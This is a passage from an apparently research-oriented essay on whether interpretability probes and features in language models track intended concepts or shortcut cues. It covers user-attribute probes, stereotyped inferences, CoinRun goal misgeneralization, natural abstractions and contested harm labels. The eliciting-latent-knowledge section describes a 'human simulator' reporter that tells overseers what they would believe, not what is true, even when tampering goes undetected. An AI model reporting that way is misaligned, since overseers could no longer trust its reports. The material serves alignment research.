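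Nguyen concludes that training a chat model probably entangles the assistant's character with the model's prediction of the user. The evidence is mostly output probabilities from artificial prompts, and one small Gemma model showed a slight bias the other way. Still, a researcher who looks inside a chat model for its prediction of the user may partly be measuring the assistant's character.

### Probes for the person typing

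Other work looks for the model's representation of its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for four user attributes on Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had few conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they asked two language models to role-play people of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they appended the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at its last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on held-out conversations.

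To check how much of this accuracy the wording alone could explain, Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters.

| Attribute | Probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, tested on another model's role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | no data |
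| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The probes did no better than the wording classifier, within the margin of error. The last column shows the classifier's results when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat. The drop suggests that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's way of portraying each group.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that the probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggested that the probes were not relying only on the raw text. But deeper layers might also make verbal cues in that text easier for a linear probe to use. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user, because the role-play was written to reveal the attribute.

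Real people were harder to classify. Chen and colleagues showed the probes' output to 19 participants as they chatted. After six turns, the average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%. Guessing "adult", "female" and "college" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 belonged to the "adult" age group, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

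The directions affected the model's answers. When the researchers added them to the activations, GPT-4 could match 80% to 93% of the resulting pairs of answers to the intended attributes, depending on the attribute. The researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, without the appended sentence. Those probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes, but their directions changed the answers more reliably, with 93% to 100% of pairs matched. In one case, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

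This shows that the model relies on something the directions encode, which could equally be a stereotype or an estimate of who is typing. One male participant noticed that the dashboard listed him as female and that the model kept suggesting dresses. The probe got his gender wrong but apparently detected the assumption behind the model's answers, so "the user's gender" is an ambiguous label for what the probe measures.

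### Stereotyped topics and stated identity

A model's only information about the person is the text, so it has to use cues. Treating them as evidence is reasonable if the model weighs them sensibly and gives priority to what the person has said outright. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether models do this, using artificial conversations in which they controlled both the cues and the person's explicit statements.

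The probes' training data consisted only of introductions. Some gave the user's identity, as in "Hello I am a 16-year-old", while others gave none and were labelled "no information". The probes therefore could not learn stereotypes from their labels, whereas Chen and colleagues' probes could. The simulated user then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some stereotypically associated with a group. For instance, the user might say that their favourite food was miso soup.

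When users had not stated their race, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral interests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 24.6% and zero. Interests such as a preference for miso soup may be some evidence of a person's race, but they hardly justify near certainty.

The probes were more accurate when users stated their identity. In neutral conversations, Llama's probes still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time after six rounds. But if a user stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, these probes gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

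Some of these errors may come from the probes, which were trained only on introductions but applied to longer conversations. On Gemma, their predictions became more random over time even when the topics were neutral. But the probabilities the models themselves gave to the different groups also shifted towards the stereotypes, so the probes cannot explain all of the errors.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked at whether such cues affect recommendations. They wrote matched conversations, with and without cues to a user's race, gender or age, and ended each with the same request for five films. For each pair, they measured how far the cue moved the activations:

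s = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖.

Here h_request is the activation for the request alone. Across five models, s correlated with the change in recommended films, by as much as 0.87. The correlation was weak where a cue did not change the recommendations. Removing the direction of the difference while the model wrote its answer could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

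The model therefore relies on the cue and does not merely represent it. But the cued conversations also differ in subject. A mention of playground games might lead to children's films without any inference about the user's age.

### Real conversations

Two large collections of real conversations include users' own reports of their age, gender and other attributes. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on these conversations, with no participant in both the training and the test data. The probes usually beat simple baselines in some later layers, but not by much. The best F1 scores were about 0.4 with all the groups included and about 0.7 with two groups of equal size. A much larger model, Kimi K2.6, guessed seven attributes directly from the conversations, and did better than always choosing the most common group for only two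 of them, gender and English proficiency.

Expertise is also hard to infer. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports that language models often change their judgement of how much a user knows about a given question. Some methods looked consistent only because they output "unknown" about 90% of the time. Users can also paste jargon-heavy questions from the web, so expert wording may not reflect their own expertise.

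In the real conversations, the topic predicted the models' advice better than the person's group did. Neplenbroek and colleagues followed each conversation with questions about what salary to ask for, then compared the average recommendations that pairs of users received from Gemma 3 12B:

| Average difference between two users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
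| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $180 to the difference, while changing the group added between $3 and $14. Even two users with the same topic and group got quite different recommendations, so neither explains most of the variation.

Topics can still produce differences between groups. Younger users had more conversations about looking for a job, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. This helps explain why younger users received slightly lower recommendations on average. Much of the difference could have come from the subject of the conversation, so the averages alone might mislead someone into thinking that the model was responding to the user's age.

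## How far the analogy from image classifiers holds

A pneumonia classifier that recognizes the hospital and a "harm" feature that tracks alarming words seem to fail in the same way. The argument from the first to the second has four steps:

1. People checked the feature's label on data where the concept and some cue nearly always occur together.
2. Many different features fit such data about equally well.
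3. Neither training nor the search for the feature favours the one people intended.
4. Agreement on that data is therefore weak evidence of agreement on data where the concept and the cue come apart.

Step 1 is a claim about a particular dataset, so it can be true for some features and not others. It holds for harm probes trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, but not for the role probes of Ye and colleagues, who placed every passage under every tag.

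Step 2 is close to a mathematical fact. In the earlier task, a network decides whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum. If the rule for adding them is fixed, the network only has to learn to read digits. It gets every answer right if it replaces each digit with any digit of the same parity, or each with any digit of the opposite parity. Either way there are five choices for each of the ten digits, so 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, solutions get every answer right, and only one of them reads the digits correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues show that the number of such unintended solutions can grow exponentially. They also mention driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights because the car must stop for both.

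Language models differ most from image classifiers at step 3. The step often holds for probes, which people fit to labels as they would any other classifier. Neurons and latents form without those labels, so the step needs separate support in their case.

Bayes' rule shows how much each step contributes. For a feature that tracks either the concept or the cue,

odds after the check = odds before the check × P(agreement | concept) / P(agreement | cue).

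If the concept and the cue never separate in the data, the last fraction is 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged. In the earlier example, where they separate in 1% of cases, a perfect score on 100 items multiplies the odds by only 1/0.37, or 2.7, which would raise 50% confidence in the label to 73%. The image audits are good evidence that this fraction is often near 1. They provide much less evidence about the odds before the check, and most of the arguments for and against the analogy are about those odds.

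### When the cue is human judgement

Someone who suspects that an image classifier relies on grass to recognize cows can test this by photographing cows on beaches. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a shortcut that can't be tested this way, because nobody can collect the cases where it fails.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. A predictor that gets the footage right in such cases must have some information about the tampering. The developers therefore train a reporter to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer.

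Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

| Scene | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | yes | yes |
| Theft with obvious tampering | no | no |
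| Theft with tampering that people can't detect | no | yes |

Only the first two kinds of scene can appear in training with reliable labels. If people sometimes label them wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes. More labels from the same people would not help, since the cue is the labelling process itself.

A "harm" probe could have the same flaw. It might track whether a request would lead to harm, or whether a labeller would think so. The two differ when a request is an innocent-looking step in a harmful plan that the labeller doesn't recognize.

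It is still unclear how likely such a reporter is. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible network that defeats it, however improbable. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. They find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, but say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. Their example therefore supports step 2 but does not settle step 3.

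Attempts to steer training towards the translator have met similar counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without reporting what the state contains. Training is more likely to produce such a reporter when simulating a person is much simpler than translating. If the predictor already had a feature close to the human idea of "the diamond is there", translating might be the simpler of the two.

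### An agent that learned where the coin was

The vault is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained agents that learned a shortcut instead of the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

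When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Its skills had carried over to the new levels without the goal its developers intended. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

By then, other researchers had examined a CoinRun agent's network and found a feature for coins. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) grouped the activations in one layer into a small number of features. They labelled each feature by hand from the parts of the screen that activated it most, and labelled one "Coin". They also estimated each feature's effect on the network's value estimate, which is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level. Coins seemed to raise it. At one point the value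 estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

Langosco's team ran the same published network on levels where the coin had been moved, and it too went to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin on the way. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, but the team's own agents, trained on that version, behaved the same way. Without the moved-coin test, it would have been natural to conclude that this agent was trying to get the coin.

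Langosco and colleagues tested what the value estimate responded to by comparing it on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Because the coin and the wall always appear together in ordinary levels, an analysis of those levels alone can easily attribute the wall's effect to the coin.

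Even "get to the wall" would have been the wrong label for the agent's goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different shortcuts.

"Coin" could still have been an accurate label for what the feature detected. Langosco's team repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins and found several features that responded to coins, often together with a buzzsaw or coloured ground, but none that did so regardless of context. They considered this inconclusive. Because they derived new features from these levels, the original coin feature might still have been present but not among those they found. Even an accurate coin detector would not have shown what the agent was trying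 to reach. Similarly, a language model could have an accurate "harm" feature without aiming to avoid harm.

### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to assign a higher prior probability to a label being right. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes it as the claim that many different kinds of mind will converge on some of the same concepts, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. In his description, these concepts also mostly summarize information that still matters far from its source, such as the position of a cat but not of each of its hairs.

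Wentworth's main evidence is how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and non-apples. Finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images, but a baby needs one or two. So babies must already have a short list of concepts that words are likely to name. If neural networks arrive at the same list, a few labelled examples might also be enough to find the right feature in a network.

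The hypothesis that networks represent a short list of natural concepts only partly helps against shortcuts. It rules out bizarre combinations of pixels, but the usual shortcut cues are natural concepts too, such as grass in pictures of cows or the hospital in pneumonia detection. In Waterbirds, the pretrained network already had usable features for the bird, yet the classifier trained on top of it still relied heavily on the background. The hypothesis is mainly about which concepts a network represents, and a shortcut can arise when someone picks among them.

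Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concepts are certain to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable Λ must account for everything that links the observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one exactly when her variable can also be computed from either observation alone:

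Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The condition is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially accounts for the link between them. It is sufficient because anything that can be learned from either observation alone is part of what links them, and Bob's variable must contain all of that. For example, two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which can be measured in either, and nothing else connects them. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

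The topic of a long text comes close to meeting this condition. You can tell from either half of a bomb-making manual that it is about bombs. The harmfulness of a short request often doesn't meet it. "How can I kill a" could end with "Python process" or "person", and neither the opening nor the ending is enough on its own to tell whether the request is harmful. The theorem then gives no guarantee for that way of dividing the text, although a model may still represent the distinction. Even where the guarantee applies, Alice's variable might be a complicated function of Bob's that no linear probe could find. The theorem also requires both to make the same predictions about text, and people and language models don't.

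The evidence on whether networks converge in practice is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's programme, mentions that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use. Different image networks also often learn similar features. But some features appear in one network and not in another. In one study of small mathematical tasks, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

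Wentworth also accepts that good performance doesn't require natural concepts, because a network could in principle scramble its inputs, work on the scrambled version and unscramble the result. On this view, something else in training must push networks towards natural concepts, such as a bias towards solutions that keep working when the data change a little. That claim is empirical, and the shortcut experiments show that the bias is not always strong enough to produce natural concepts.

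### Varied data and causal tests

Training on every kind of text rewards a language model for distinguishing cues from concepts, which training a narrow image classifier does not. Experiments in CoinRun provide some evidence that such variety matters. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels.

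The kind of variety matters as well. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within an area near one corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large. The ordinary CoinRun levels also varied in layout, but this did not teach the agent whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

Hilton and colleagues suggested that networks develop features people can interpret when the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. On average, the researchers judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. However, they could partly guess which agents had seen more levels, and Hilton and colleagues call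 the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, the agent developed a recognizable coin feature because the layout varied, but that feature revealed so little about the goal because the coin's position didn't vary enough.

The same may be true of language models. Their training text is varied enough to produce many recognizable features, which weakens step 3 for the features themselves. But this variety doesn't weaken step 3 for a probe trained on two collections of prompts, for a name based on a few dozen texts, or for distinctions that the training text seldom requires, such as the one that role tags mark.

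Causal tests are a further advantage over most of the image audits. By changing a feature inside the network, a researcher can separate its effect from those of features that usually occur with it, without finding new data. Hilton and colleagues edited their agent's weights to blind it to the feature labelled as a buzzsaw, an obstacle in the game, and ran it on 10,000 levels. The edited agent failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37% before the edit, while its failures from other causes hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws.

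The edit evidently left the agent with other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels by hitting one. The edit had only about two-fifths of that effect.

The published edits covered buzzsaws and enemies but not coins. Blinding the agent to coins might have exposed the shortcut even in ordinary levels, because an agent that just runs to the end would still have finished. That test would work only if the edit removed the coin and left the wall alone. As in the worked example, deleting a direction found in data where the coin and the wall always appear together may remove both. So causal tests can show that a network relies on a feature, but to tell whether that feature is the concept or the cue, researchers still need to separate the two, either in the inputs or in how they find the direction.

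### Labels without a reference standard

All of these tests work only if someone knows the right answer. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond partly because they are not "philosophically fraught". Pneumonia is similar. Doctors can misdiagnose it, but a second hospital can check the diagnosis using the same definition.

No laboratory test exists for harm. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People disagree about how to apply them, each side has respectable arguments, and no further evidence would end the dispute. Harm seems partly like this. People can agree on every fact about a request for lock-picking advice, including how often burglars use such advice, and still disagree about whether answering is harmful.

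Annotators' disagreements also correlate with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) reported that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The same label could therefore stand for different concepts in two datasets labelled by different groups.

This limits how well any feature can score. Let q(x) be the share of people who would call request x harmful. A feature that always follows the majority agrees with a randomly chosen labeller as often as any feature can, which is

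average over x of max(q(x), 1 − q(x)).

Suppose people agree on the label for every request in the training collection, but split 60–40 on 30% of the requests in a new one. The best possible score then falls from 100% to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%, even if the model uses no shortcut. A feature could also match one group's concept perfectly but often differ from everyone else's.

Contested labels also weaken the argument from natural concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that human values might not be natural abstractions even if many other concepts are. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that some words are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions" and suggests looking for them in politics. A model may well share the concepts of poisoning and theft with people. But "harm" may group many such concepts within a boundary that people negotiate, and there is no particular reason to expect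 a model that predicts text to draw that boundary where a given set of labellers did.

The labels discussed under "user" differ in this respect. The software definitively determines whether a token is in the user section. Whose wishes the model should serve is partly a question of values, though a company can settle it for its own product by writing a rule.

Disagreement among people about what is harmful doesn't explain some of a harm probe's failures. Hardly anyone would call "How to make a bread" harmful, yet most of the probes that Wang and colleagues tested on edited prompts flagged requests like it. Researchers can separate these failures from those that reflect disagreement by collecting several people's labels for each request. If the feature differs from the majority label mainly on requests that divide people, the label may be at fault as much as the feature. But if it differs on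 requests that everyone labels the same way, the feature is tracking something other than what any of them meant by harm.
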